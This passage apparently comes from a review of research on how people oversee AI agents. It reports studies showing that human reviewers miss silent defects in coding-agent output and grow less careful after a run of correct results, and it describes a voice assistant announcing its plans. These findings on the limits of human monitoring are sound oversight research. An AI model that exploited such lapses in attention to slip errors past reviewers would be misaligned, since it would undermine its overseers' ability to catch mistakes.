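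Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found overconfidence among 36 people who supervised a coding agent, as Towers and colleagues had with game-playing agents. The coding agent showed no plan. Participants received its finished code for six short tasks, two of which had a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants together fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

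In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should cancel out. Running the example supplied with the task again would reveal nothing. The researchers traced how far people got across all 71 cases:

| What participants did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Went beyond the required check | 65 |
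| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a defect without a targeted test of this kind. The largest drop is between the first two rows, so most people were willing to check but many didn't know what to check. A plan could help if it included a criterion such as "a charge and an equal refund add up to zero". Developers who used Waypoint often asked for such tests, but no one has measured whether including them in a plan helps people find silent defects.

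People also seemed to relax quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came directly after one whose checks had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, reviewers are least careful after a run of good results, which is when a mostly reliable agent will make its next mistake.

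Both sets of studies measured how well people found errors after the agent had finished. Neither shows whether approving a plan beforehand makes people better or worse at finding them.

### Announcing the next steps

An assistant can also announce its plan without asking for approval. Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Are You Doing?* with 45 people in a stationary model of a car. Participants gave a voice assistant requests such as navigating to a contact's address and adding a charging stop if the battery would run low. In some trials the assistant stayed silent until it had finished, and in others it announced its planned steps and interim results aloud and on a screen. For part of the experiment, participants also had to keep a simulated car in its lane.

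The announcements made the assistant seem much faster, with a standardised effect of 1.01, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. Trust rose by 0.38 and workload fell by 0.26. In the study by He and colleagues, involvement in planning increased workload, but those participants had to find and repair mistakes, whereas participants in the car didn't have to do anything about the announcements. The assistant announced its plan and its interim results together, so the experiment can't show how much the plan itself contributed.

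In interviews, participants wanted detailed announcements at first and fewer as the assistant proved reliable, but they wanted the detail back for new or important requests. An assistant that worked this way would be more pleasant to use, but people would have less to check just as their attention is likely to fade. The study measured people's impressions of the assistant but did not test whether they approved the right plans, predicted its actions or noticed mistakes, so it is unclear whether the rise in trust was deserved.

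### Predicting what the plan leaves out

None of these studies asked people to predict what an agent would do in a situation its plan didn't cover. Researchers could test this with the aquarium task by showing people a plan that includes looking up ticket prices, then asking what the agent will do if it can't find the price for children. It might ask the user, search another website or make an estimate. The researchers would then run the agent many times with that price missing, since a language model may not make the same choice each time, and compare its choices with the predictions.

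Good predictions would help people detect errors. If a user expects the agent to estimate a price instead of asking them for it, they know to check that number in the final answer, or they can add a line to the plan telling the agent to stop and ask. They have no reason to check the price if they expect the agent to ask.
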